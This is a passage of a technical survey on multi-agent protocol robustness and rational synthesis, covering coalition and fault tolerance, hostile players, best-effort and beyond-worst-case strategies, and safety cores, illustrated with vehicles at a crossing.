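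Now suppose a vehicle pushing in alone does not harm the others, who still get 2. Keeping to the order is then a Nash equilibrium and immune to one arbitrary vehicle, but still not (1, 1)-robust. If C pushes in, B gets 3 by joining it and only 2 by keeping to the order. An arbitrary agent that does no direct harm can therefore still give a rational agent a reason to deviate.

Whether a group can gain may also depend on whether its members can talk. In an example from Abraham and colleagues' 2007 paper, player 3 can pass for a payoff of 1 or guess a bit that only player 1 knows. The payoff is 5 for a correct guess and −5 for a wrong one, so a blind guess averages 0 and player 3 does better to pass. If player 1 reveals the bit, player 3 gets 5, and players 1 and 2 also gain on average. The definition therefore lets members of a deviating group communicate freely, even if the protocol gives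 them no way to do so. A designer who uses it need not assume that agents are isolated, an assumption that failed in the July 2026 incident.

### How many agents a protocol needs

A trusted mediator makes many of these problems easy. At a crossing, for instance, a traffic controller could pick a vehicle at random and tell everyone that it goes first. Abraham and colleagues ask when n agents can replace such a mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, without losing (k, t)-robustness. The answer depends on what other resources the agents have.

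| Enough agents if | What else the agents need | Smallest n for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | 10 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviation | 8 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A channel that sends everyone the same message | 7 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | 6 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | 4 |

In the last three rows, the replacement is only approximate, so agents may still gain a small amount ε by deviating. Abraham and colleagues prove that the first four limits are tight in general. With fewer agents and the same resources, the agents can't reproduce some equilibria without the mediator, though they may be able to in a particular game.

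The table applies when messages arrive within a known time. If they can take arbitrarily long, the agents can't tell a slow participant from one that will never answer, so they have to continue without some honest agents. Then n > 4(k + t) is enough, which means 13 agents for k = 2 and t = 1. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, prove that this bound is also tight. If agents can punish deviation, n > 3k + 4t is enough, but it is not known whether fewer agents would be.

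Punishment reduces the coefficient of k but not that of t, because it deters only agents that care about their payoffs. A secret-sharing protocol in Abraham and colleagues' 2006 paper illustrates this deterrence. Each agent holds one share of a secret, and the agents can learn the secret only by combining all the shares. In every round, they exchange new shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and are otherwise worthless. The agents can't tell which kind they have until they combine them.

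An agent that withholds its share learns the secret alone if the round is real. If the round is fake, the others notice the missing share and stop, and nobody learns the secret. Suppose learning the secret with everyone else is worth 1, learning it alone is worth 5, and never learning it is worth 0. If each round is real with probability α, withholding is worth 5α on average, so a rational agent gains nothing by withholding as long as α is at most 1/5. With α = 1/5, the agents learn the secret after five rounds on average. An arbitrary agent might withhold its share anyway, so a protocol that tolerates t such agents has to work with t shares missing.

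### When cooperation costs something

Alvisi and Wong (2013), in *Reasoning with MAD Distributed Systems*, doubt that (k, t)-robustness is practical for services in which sending messages uses bandwidth. They find that when such a service must also tolerate t faults, it has robust equilibria only in very limited circumstances.

Suppose ten computers each hold one part of a file, and any nine parts are enough to restore it. The service still works if one computer sends nothing. But if the other nine send their parts, a rational computer can avoid the work of sending its own and lose nothing. The spare part that protects the service against a fault also gives each computer a reason not to send, so everyone sending is not a Nash equilibrium.

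The BAR model avoids this problem by assuming that rational computers are pessimistic. A rational computer that expects one Byzantine computer to stay silent considers its own part necessary and sends it. Alvisi and Wong list this pessimism as a limitation of the model. Users who notice that faults are rare may stop contributing, and the service could then fail even without a malicious computer. Alvisi and Wong conclude that a practical guarantee must include what rational agents believe about Byzantine ones.

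Alvisi and Wong also object to requiring one strategy that is best for every possible group. Colluders tend to trust one another, so they can often use more efficient protocols among themselves than strangers can. Alvisi and Wong therefore let an agent's prescribed strategy depend on whom it colludes with. Group members can then keep the advantages of working together and still have no reason to deviate from the protocol.

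### Hostile players in rational synthesis

Rational synthesis can also allow for agents that only want the system to fail. Kupferman and Shenwald (2022), in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, combine its cooperative and non-cooperative forms. The designer can suggest strategies τ_C to some opponents but has no influence over the strategies τ_N of the others. The problem is to find

∃σ ∃τ_C (some τ_N completes an equilibrium, and φ holds for every τ_N that does).

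The requirement that some equilibrium exist rules out vacuous solutions.

This formula covers hostile players without a new quantifier because, as Kupferman and Shenwald note, a hostile player is equivalent to an ordinary opponent whose goal is ¬φ. Hostile players appear only in this remark in the 2022 conference version, but the journal version, *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (2024), includes them in its general definition of the problem.

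If the hostile players are among those the designer cannot influence, this gives worst-case protection against them, as it does with a single opponent whose goal is ¬φ. If they have strategies τ_H to which the rational agents could respond with an equilibrium τ_R that makes φ false, then τ_H and τ_R together form an equilibrium, and σ is not a solution. Apart from the requirement that an equilibrium exist, the condition when all opponents are of this kind is therefore

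∃σ ∀τ_H ∀τ_R (if τ_R is an equilibrium given σ and τ_H, then φ holds).

The system must handle anything the hostile agents could do, but only rational responses from the others. Those responses are rational given τ_H, the hostile agents' behavior, so the formula assumes that the rational agents correctly anticipate both the system and the hostile agents.

The cooperative form gives less protection when several players are hostile. Suppose two of them each control a switch, and a crash happens only if both switches are on. Leaving both off is an equilibrium, because neither player can cause a crash alone. The cooperative form accepts this as a solution, although the two could cause a crash together. A designer should therefore class hostile players as non-cooperative or merge them into one player, as classical synthesis does.

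Hostile players make the cooperative problem harder. Without them, solving it takes time polynomial in the size of the game, exponential in the length of φ, and doubly exponential in the lengths of the opponents' goals. A hostile player has the goal ¬φ, so the time becomes doubly exponential in the length of φ as well. This is unavoidable because the problem with a single hostile opponent is ordinary synthesis. Solving the non-cooperative problem already takes time doubly exponential in the length of every goal, so hostile players do not move it to a higher complexity class.

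### Harm that costs the attackers nothing

Secure equilibria protect against single agents that would harm others only if they could do so without harming themselves. Brice studies strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm another player without also harming at least one of its own members. He argues that they are a suitable model for safe protocols among agents who do not trust one another.

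In a fair exchange, Alice and Bob want to swap signed contracts over a network. If Alice sends hers first, Bob can keep it and send nothing. This harms Alice without making Bob worse off, so the plan in which both send is a Nash equilibrium but not a secure one.

A third party, Carol, can solve this problem by collecting both contracts and delivering them only when she has both. If Bob withholds his contract, he misses out on Alice's. But Carol could still help Bob cheat by giving him Alice's contract and throwing his away. If Carol has no stake in the exchange, neither of them loses anything by doing this, so the equilibrium is not strong secure. It becomes strong secure if Carol automatically receives a fee when, and only when, both contracts have been delivered, because she would lose that fee by helping Bob cheat.

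Strong security covers coalitions of any size, but not agents that accept a loss to cause harm. In the three-vehicle example, a vehicle that pushes in alone harms the others but loses 1 itself, so 1-immunity rules this out and strong security does not. Two vehicles that push in together both gain and harm the third, so keeping to the order is not a strong secure equilibrium.

Brice proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a parity game has a strong secure equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges. Parity games are a standard type of game in which the players' goals depend on what happens infinitely often.

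### Malice and fear

Arbitrary agents also affect the rest of the population through what others believe about them. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) studied this with a game in which computer owners decide whether to install antivirus software. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to unprotected neighbours. Malicious players can make the outcome worse for the selfish ones, and the paper introduces the price of malice to measure this loss. But if the selfish players are very risk-averse, the presence of malicious players can improve the outcome.

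Both effects can occur with five computers in a row. Protection costs 1 and an infection costs 2. A computer in an unprotected cluster of s computers catches the virus with probability s/5, so its expected loss is 2s/5. This is 0.8 in a cluster of two and 1.2 in a cluster of three, so an owner buys protection only to avoid a cluster of three or more. In one equilibrium, only computer 3, in the middle, has protection.

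| Situation | Computers with protection | Total cost to the owners of 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer 3 is honest | 3 | 3.2 |
| Computer 3 falsely claims to have protection, and the others believe it | None | 8.0 |
| The claim is false, and each owner allows for one liar in the worst place | 2 and 4 | 2.8 |

In the last row, the owner of computer 2 fears being in a cluster with 1 and 3, and the owner of computer 4 fears being in one with 3 and 5. Both buy protection, which also keeps the virus from spreading between the others. The four honest owners are better off than when computer 3 had protection and nobody lied.

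A designer cannot rely on this benefit, because the same fears also allow an equilibrium in which computers 1 and 4 have protection and the four owners pay 3.2, as they did without a liar. The malicious computer does the most damage when the others trust it, so a guarantee that holds among wary agents may fail once a period without trouble has made them less wary.

### Who chooses k and t

A guarantee that holds with up to t arbitrary agents is only as credible as the evidence that there are no more than t. Aiyer and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to admit each member under a single identity, as a university can do with students in a dormitory. Their backup service is not meant for open networks, where one attacker could join under thousands of names and exceed t.

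The limit k is harder to justify. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues defended a small k by arguing that large coalitions are difficult to form and coordinate. In 2007 they added that the right limit may depend on the payoffs. If a group of 20 would gain a great deal by deviating, a designer should not assume that k = 3 just because coordination is difficult.

Neither argument works well for agents that are copies of one AI model. Controlled membership can ensure that 11 agents have 11 different owners, but not that they fail independently. Suppose a protocol for 11 agents tolerates three Byzantine ones, as the formula 3f + 2 allows, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than three fail on the same day is about 3 in a million. If all 11 run the same model and fail on the same inputs, the chance is 1 in 100.

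Counting models would be better than counting agents. If all the agents running any one model might fail at once, and no model runs more than m of the n agents, the protocol must tolerate m Byzantine agents, which requires n ≥ 3m + 2. Three models could run at most 3m agents, so the population needs at least four models. For example, with m = 3, 11 agents could be split 3, 3, 3 and 2 among four models. Adding more agents that run the same three models never makes the protocol safe against the failure of one model.

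Even four models may not be enough, because different models can share a weakness. Changing KataGo's type of neural network did not remove its main weakness. An opponent that looks for shared weaknesses makes the problem worse, since the same attack may work on every agent that has the weakness.

Copies also undermine the argument for a small k. If they receive the same information and choose deterministically, they all make the same choice, so they can deviate together without forming a coalition. Large groups can also form among agents that communicate. With 1,200 agents, a protocol that requires n > 3(k + t) can tolerate at most 399 deviating agents in total, far fewer than the roughly 700 that joined the July 2026 attack.

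## Demanding different guarantees against different opponents

So far, each guarantee has paired one specification with one opponent set. A designer can instead divide the specification into parts and choose an opponent set for each. Fisman and colleagues suggest this at the end of their paper on rational synthesis. Besides the system's goal φ, the designer would write a formula that the system must satisfy in every environment, however irrational the agents are. This formula would typically be weaker than φ, so any run that satisfies φ would also satisfy it.

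### A core and a further goal

Call the formula that must hold against every opponent the core, and write it ψ. If the designer uses the non-cooperative form of rational synthesis for φ, the problem is to find a σ such that

- for every τ, the run of σ against τ satisfies ψ, and
- for every τ in E(σ), the run of σ against τ satisfies φ.

In the crossing game, the core is G ¬crash, and φ also requires A to cross eventually. E(σ) contains B's best responses to σ.

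| Requirement | Opponents | Go-first | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crash | Every B | Fails, because B may go in round 1 | Passes |
| Eventually cross | Every best-responding B | Passes | Passes |

Without a core, rational synthesis accepts both strategies. With the core, A cannot go while B might go in the same round, so A has to wait until B has crossed. All of B's best responses get B across, and A then reaches its goal by following. The solutions are yield and slower versions of it, in which A waits extra rounds before following. The designer still relies on B's rationality, but only to get A across. If B is irrational, A may wait forever but does not crash.

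A single strategy must meet both requirements, which can be impossible even if each is realizable on its own. Suppose A must be across after round 1. Go-first achieves this against every best-responding B, and yield satisfies the core against every B. No strategy does both, because A can meet the deadline only by going in round 1, and doing so does not satisfy the core against every B. A later deadline does not help, because A would have to follow B, and B is indifferent between going in round 1 and going in round 50. If B slightly preferred to cross sooner, it would respond to yield by going in round 1, and A could guarantee being across after two rounds.

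When the core is a safety property, a synthesis tool can enforce it before considering anyone's goals. The tool starts with all the states in which nothing bad has happened. It then removes every state where, whatever action the system takes, some reply leads outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The system satisfies the core against every opponent exactly when it starts in one of the remaining states and only takes actions that keep it among them whatever the reply. The tool can delete all other actions and solve the rational synthesis problem in the game that is left. In the crossing game, A may then always wait, but may go only once B has crossed.

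This shortcut fails if the core contains a liveness property, because no list of permitted actions can rule out endless delay. For example, if A must eventually deliver a parcel, it can harmlessly delay at any single step, but not forever.

### Two vehicles that both yield

If the companies that build A and B both use this layered specification, both vehicles yield and stand still forever. The vehicles then fail only on liveness, and someone can still fix this by moving one of them.

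A rule that the vehicle on the right goes first would get the vehicles moving, but it conflicts with the core. The vehicle on the right would rely on the other to wait, while the core requires it to be safe even if the other does not wait. The designer would have to weaken the core, for example to "never crash into a vehicle that respects priority".

The designers could instead change the game. Suppose each vehicle can lock its own wheels for one round, and the other can see the lock before it moves. A can then safely go while B is locked, whatever B intends. Before each round, each vehicle tosses a coin to decide whether to lock itself. If exactly one is locked, the other crosses. This happens half the time, so it takes two rounds on average for one of them to cross.

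Drawing a round at random, as in the worst-case analysis, left some risk of a crash. The locks remove that risk if they work and the vehicles detect them correctly. A hostile B can still keep A waiting by never locking its wheels and never crossing.

### Best-effort strategies

A designer who does not trust B to be rational can still ask A to try to cross. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, argues that a player should keep trying even in states where it cannot guarantee a win, since the actual opponent may not play as well as the worst-case one.

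Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with the goal G F(o ∧ X i), where the system controls o and the environment controls i. The goal requires o to be true infinitely often with i true one step later. The system cannot guarantee the goal because the environment may never make i true, but it has a better chance of meeting it by always setting o to true than by never doing so.

A best-effort strategy is an admissible strategy for the system itself. After every history that can occur, it must guarantee the goal if any strategy could do so from that point. If none could, it must keep a chance of success if there is one.

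As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains, such a strategy will therefore enforce a goal if the environment's cooperation makes it enforceable. In the crossing example, A cannot enforce φ at the start, but it can once B has crossed. From then on, a best-effort strategy for A must ensure that A eventually crosses.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) compares best-effort strategies with two stricter kinds. A winning strategy succeeds against every opponent, and a dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative against each opponent. Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so a designer who asks for best effort still gets a worst-case guarantee whenever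 one is possible.

However, best effort alone is not enough for the crossing game. Go-first and yield are both undominated, so a tool that searches only for a best-effort strategy for φ may return either.

The core also solves this problem. If A may choose only among strategies that never crash against any B, then yield is dominant among them, because they all have to wait for B and yield gets A across whenever B goes. The designer reaches the same strategy as with the rationality assumption, without needing to know B's goal. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) similarly restricts the comparison to strategies that always respect the preconditions of their actions, and requires one that no other such strategy dominates.

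### What best effort costs

Bloem and colleagues report that Faella found a simple way to construct these strategies for some common kinds of goal. The system plays an ordinary winning strategy wherever it has one, and elsewhere it plays as if the environment were cooperating. The method works for goals that a player can pursue without remembering the past and that do not depend on any finite beginning of the run.

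*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) studies goals and environment assumptions written in temporal logic. It proves that finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete. This is the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis, which returns no strategy when none can guarantee the goal, though an individual problem may still take longer to solve with best-effort synthesis.

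*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) compares three implementations of best-effort synthesis for goals over finite runs. The fastest performed better than leading tools that compute only worst-case strategies.

Damm and Finkbeiner look for dominant strategies, which, unlike best-effort strategies, may not exist. Bloem and colleagues report that for a single process, this method finds a dominant strategy or proves that there is none in doubly exponential time. The method is especially useful for systems with several processes, where ordinary synthesis can be undecidable. If the specification is known to have dominant strategies, the method can still find them for these systems, and for safety properties it can construct the processes separately.

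A best-effort strategy always exists, so a tool that synthesizes one never has to return "unrealizable". The designer therefore gets no warning when no strategy wins against every opponent. The best available strategy may succeed against only one opponent, so the designer should also check whether the strategy is a winning one.

### A worst-case limit and a good average

Many requirements concern amounts, such as time or fuel, rather than yes-or-no outcomes. The commuter described by Randour may want a journey that is short on average and never exceeds an acceptable time.

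Bruyère, Filiot, Randour and Raskin (2014) introduced beyond-worst-case synthesis for this purpose in *Meet Your Expectations with Guarantees*. The designer supplies a random model τ* of the opponent and two thresholds, m and e, with e lower than m. The problem is to find a strategy σ such that

- the cost of σ against τ is below m for every τ, and
- the average cost of σ against τ* is below e.

Suppose A can leave the crossing at any time and take an empty 15-minute detour. If A stays and B clears the crossing, A needs two more minutes to reach its destination. According to the model, B clears the crossing with probability ½ in each minute. The table shows how A's journey time depends on how long A is prepared to wait.

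| A's plan | Longest possible journey | Average journey if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the detour at once | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait up to 2 minutes, then take the detour | 17 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| Wait up to 5 minutes, then take the detour | 20 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Wait as long as necessary | No limit | 4.0 minutes |

If A must arrive within 20 minutes, it can wait for five minutes and still have time for the detour. On average, its trip then takes only about 20 seconds longer than it would with no time limit. If A planned only for the worst case, it would take the detour immediately, since a hostile B might never move.

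The predicted average depends on the model of B's behavior, but the 20-minute limit does not. If B actually clears the crossing with probability 10% per minute, a vehicle that waits up to five minutes takes 13.8 minutes on average, more than three times as long as predicted, but it still arrives within 20 minutes.

The strategy has to track how long A has waited, since A should act differently at the same crossing after two minutes than after five. Bruyère and her co-authors show that, for goals about long-run averages, the combined problem is in NP ∩ coNP, the same class as the ordinary worst-case problem.

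### Restricted Nash response

Designers may not know exactly how much worst-case loss to accept. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) use a single parameter, p, to set how much a player trusts its model of the opponent, from completely to not at all. They consider two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent follows the model with probability p and may play any strategy with probability 1 − p. A player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

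When p is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, which protects against the worst case. When p is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss does better against the model.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the opponent model assigns probability 1/2 to rock and 1/4 each to paper and scissors.

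| Probability p that the opponent follows the model | Our chances of rock, paper and scissors | Average against the model | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle row earns two thirds of the largest possible gain while risking one third of the largest possible loss. Always playing paper earns a little more if the model is right, but an opponent who notices can win every round.

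Johanson and colleagues applied the method to two-player Texas hold'em poker. The strategies they computed were substantially more robust than best responses to a model of the opponent, and still exploited the weaknesses that the model described. The method suits poker because a player can accept a limited loss in exchange for a likely gain. It is less suitable for the core of a safety specification, because it limits only the average loss and may still permit a crash.

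### Safe exploitation

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012), ask whether a player can profit from an opponent's mistakes without taking additional risk. They study games with a fixed number of rounds in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. They call a strategy safe if, whatever the opponent does, its expected total payoff is at least what the player could guarantee by playing an equilibrium strategy in every round.

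In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, we cannot safely exploit an opponent's mistakes. The equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average against every strategy, so the opponent cannot give us points while we play it. Suppose the opponent can also pass, losing 1 point and giving us 1. If it passes in round 1, we can risk playing paper in round 2. At worst, we lose that point and our total is 0.

A lucky win does not offset a later risk in the same way. Suppose we play the equilibrium strategy in round 1 and switch to paper in round 2 only if we have won. An opponent who knows this can play scissors after losing round 1. We win round 1 a third of the time and then lose round 2, so our average total is −1/3. Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore let a player risk only the average gain from the opponent's mistakes, excluding gains from luck.

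In tests on Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, the more aggressive safe strategies did significantly better than strategies restricted to equilibrium play in every round. Against strong opponents that changed their behaviour, all the safe strategies did significantly better than an unsafe best response.

A vehicle could manage a time budget this way, using minutes it saved when other drivers were courteous. But no number of earlier safe crossings makes up for a crash, so the method suits the further goals and not the core.

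### Uncertain probabilities, rational players

Worst-case and rational assumptions can also apply to different parts of the same model. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) considers games in which players choose at the same time and the next state depends partly on chance. The designer knows each probability only within an interval, for example because it was estimated from limited data. An imaginary player called nature picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

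If the two players have opposite goals, the opponent and nature have the same goal, so He and Parker merge them into a single player and get an ordinary worst-case game. If the players have separate goals, He and Parker assume that the players play a robust Nash equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium for all the probabilities in the intervals. Among these equilibria, they choose the one with the highest total payoff in the worst case.

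A game may have no robust equilibrium even if it has an equilibrium for each particular set of probabilities. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads. One is blocked with probability 50%, and the other with a probability somewhere between 40% and 60%. For each exact value, the driver has a best choice, but neither road, nor a coin toss between them, is best for all the values. The driver will still take one of the roads, but robust equilibrium does not predict which.

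To find robust equilibria, He and Parker's algorithm adds nature as a third player and computes the equilibria of the enlarged game. It then removes every candidate in which an original player could gain by deviating under some permitted probabilities. This step is necessary because nature chooses probabilities to reduce the players' total payoff, and these may not be the ones that make a particular deviation most attractive.

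In a robot-coordination benchmark with 20,450 states, allowing an error of 0.01 in the probabilities increased the running time from about 9 seconds to 48 minutes and reduced the players' total payoff from 0.49 to 0.40. For players with opposite goals, however, He and Parker report that running times stayed within a factor of two of those for exact probabilities, even for models with over two million states.

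These guarantees cover the worst-case probabilities within the intervals, but they assume that the players settle on the equilibrium with the best worst-case total. The players might play a different one. The designer must also still know which outcomes are possible, because each outcome's probability has to be either zero or certainly positive.

*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertain probabilities with adversarial opponents. It also allows for agents that see only part of the state and have limited memory. In its example, two companies share a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If only one treats it, normal water becomes better or worse with equal probability, while good or bad water returns to normal with probability 25%.

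Suppose one company always treats its wastewater and the other never does. In the long run, the water is bad 40% of the time. If each of these probabilities may be off by 5 percentage points, that figure rises to about 52% in the worst case. A small error in each step can thus make a much larger difference over time.

### Acting on an assumption while a way out remains

A system can also rely on an assumption about its opponents as long as they appear to keep to it. The system monitors their behaviour and switches to a cautious fallback strategy when they contradict the assumption. This is safe only if the system can still enforce the core when it switches.

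For a core that is a safety property, the condition is as follows. Let W be the set of states from which A can enforce the core against every opponent. A starts in W, and in each state s it may take an action a only if

for every possible reply b, the state that follows s after a and b is also in W.

Every state in W has at least one such action, because otherwise A could not enforce the core from that state. If A applies this test in every round, it never leaves W, and the core holds in every run. If switching takes d rounds, A's old plan must keep it in W during those rounds, whatever the opponents do.

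The proof does not depend on the monitor or the assumption. The monitor only determines when the assumption has stopped being useful. If the monitor reacts too late, A may lose time but will not crash.

Suppose A approaches a crossing at 10 m/s, assuming that B will stop. A needs one second to respond and can then brake at 4 m/s², so it can stop within 22.5 m. Until it is 22.5 m from the crossing, A can keep its speed and watch whether B slows down. At that point, A has to decide whether to brake without assuming that B will stop. If the crossing is 10 m wide and A is 5 m long, A needs 3.75 seconds from there to get clear. If B can drive no faster than 20 m/s, A may continue when B is more than 75 m away, and must brake otherwise. A uses the assumption to avoid slowing down too early, but no longer relies on it once it cannot stop.

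Monitoring is less useful when the first evidence against an assumption comes too late to act on. For example, a car that follows too closely because it assumes the car in front will brake gently has already left W by the time it notices hard braking.

Liveness assumptions cause a different difficulty because no finite wait contradicts them. If A yields and assumes that B will eventually go, A needs a time limit after which it takes a detour or calls an operator, even though B might have gone in the next round. The operator also needs time to take over, so the method described by Bloem and colleagues, which checks whether the environment is following a counterstrategy, keeps a minimum number of steps between the alarm and any state in which the system might fail. It is also designed to avoid calling the operator unnecessarily.

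### When the core itself is unrealizable

All these methods assume that the system can enforce its core. If the model of the crossing game allowed B to ram a waiting vehicle, no strategy would guarantee G ¬crash, and W would not contain the initial state.

The designer could then replace the core with a requirement on A's own conduct, such as "never enter the crossing before B has crossed". A can enforce this against every B, but the new core protects the people in A only from collisions that A's own movement would cause. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes a similar change by requiring that an automated car never cause an accident. The designer could also ask for best effort on the original core, so that A gets out of the way of a ramming vehicle whenever it can. This may protect the people in A better, but it is no longer a guarantee.

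Two requirements can also be enforceable separately but not together. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind A, and the designer wants the core to include "never hold up the ambulance for more than ten rounds". If B does not move, A must either delay the ambulance or risk a crash. Synthesis cannot determine which requirement to relax, so the designer must decide.

The severity of a violation and whether anyone could repair it are a better test of what belongs in the core than the distinction between safety and liveness. "Arrive within ten minutes" is a safety property even if nobody minds a short delay, whereas lives may depend on "the ambulance eventually arrives", which is a liveness property. Applying the test takes values as well as mathematics, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with the company that builds the system.

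### Exploiting a system that always yields

Once others know that A will never risk a crash, they have no reason to let it go first. With a single B, this delays A only briefly, because A can cross after B. But suppose a new vehicle arrives every round and goes ahead of A. Then A never crosses, even though every driver acts rationally and nobody crashes. The proof assumes a single best-responding B, so it does not cover this case.

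A could resist B only by giving up its core. Suppose crossing first is worth 2 to B, crossing second 1, and a crash −9. In round 1, A goes with probability ½, and if it has not gone, it yields from then on. If B goes in round 1, it gets −3.5 on average. If it waits one round and then crosses as soon as it can, it gets 1.5. A rational B that knows A's plan therefore waits because of the crash risk, and A crosses first half the time without a crash. But the risk is real, and a B that goes in round 1 anyway crashes into A half the time.

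Another system can also be designed to exploit a cautious core. In *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) construct strategies for an agent that assumes its peers will each enforce their own specification. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. If B enforces "never crash" whatever A does, B can never go before A has crossed. A designer who knows this can use go-first to guarantee φ for A, exploiting the precaution meant to make B safe.

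If B's designer reasons the same way about A, both vehicles go first and crash. In the basic method, the peers make no assumptions about one another or about the agent that relies on them. The method can be extended to any number of layers, where an agent relies on others that rely on others in turn, as long as the assumptions are never circular. Two companies that build their vehicles separately would have to agree on whose vehicle may rely on the other's caution.
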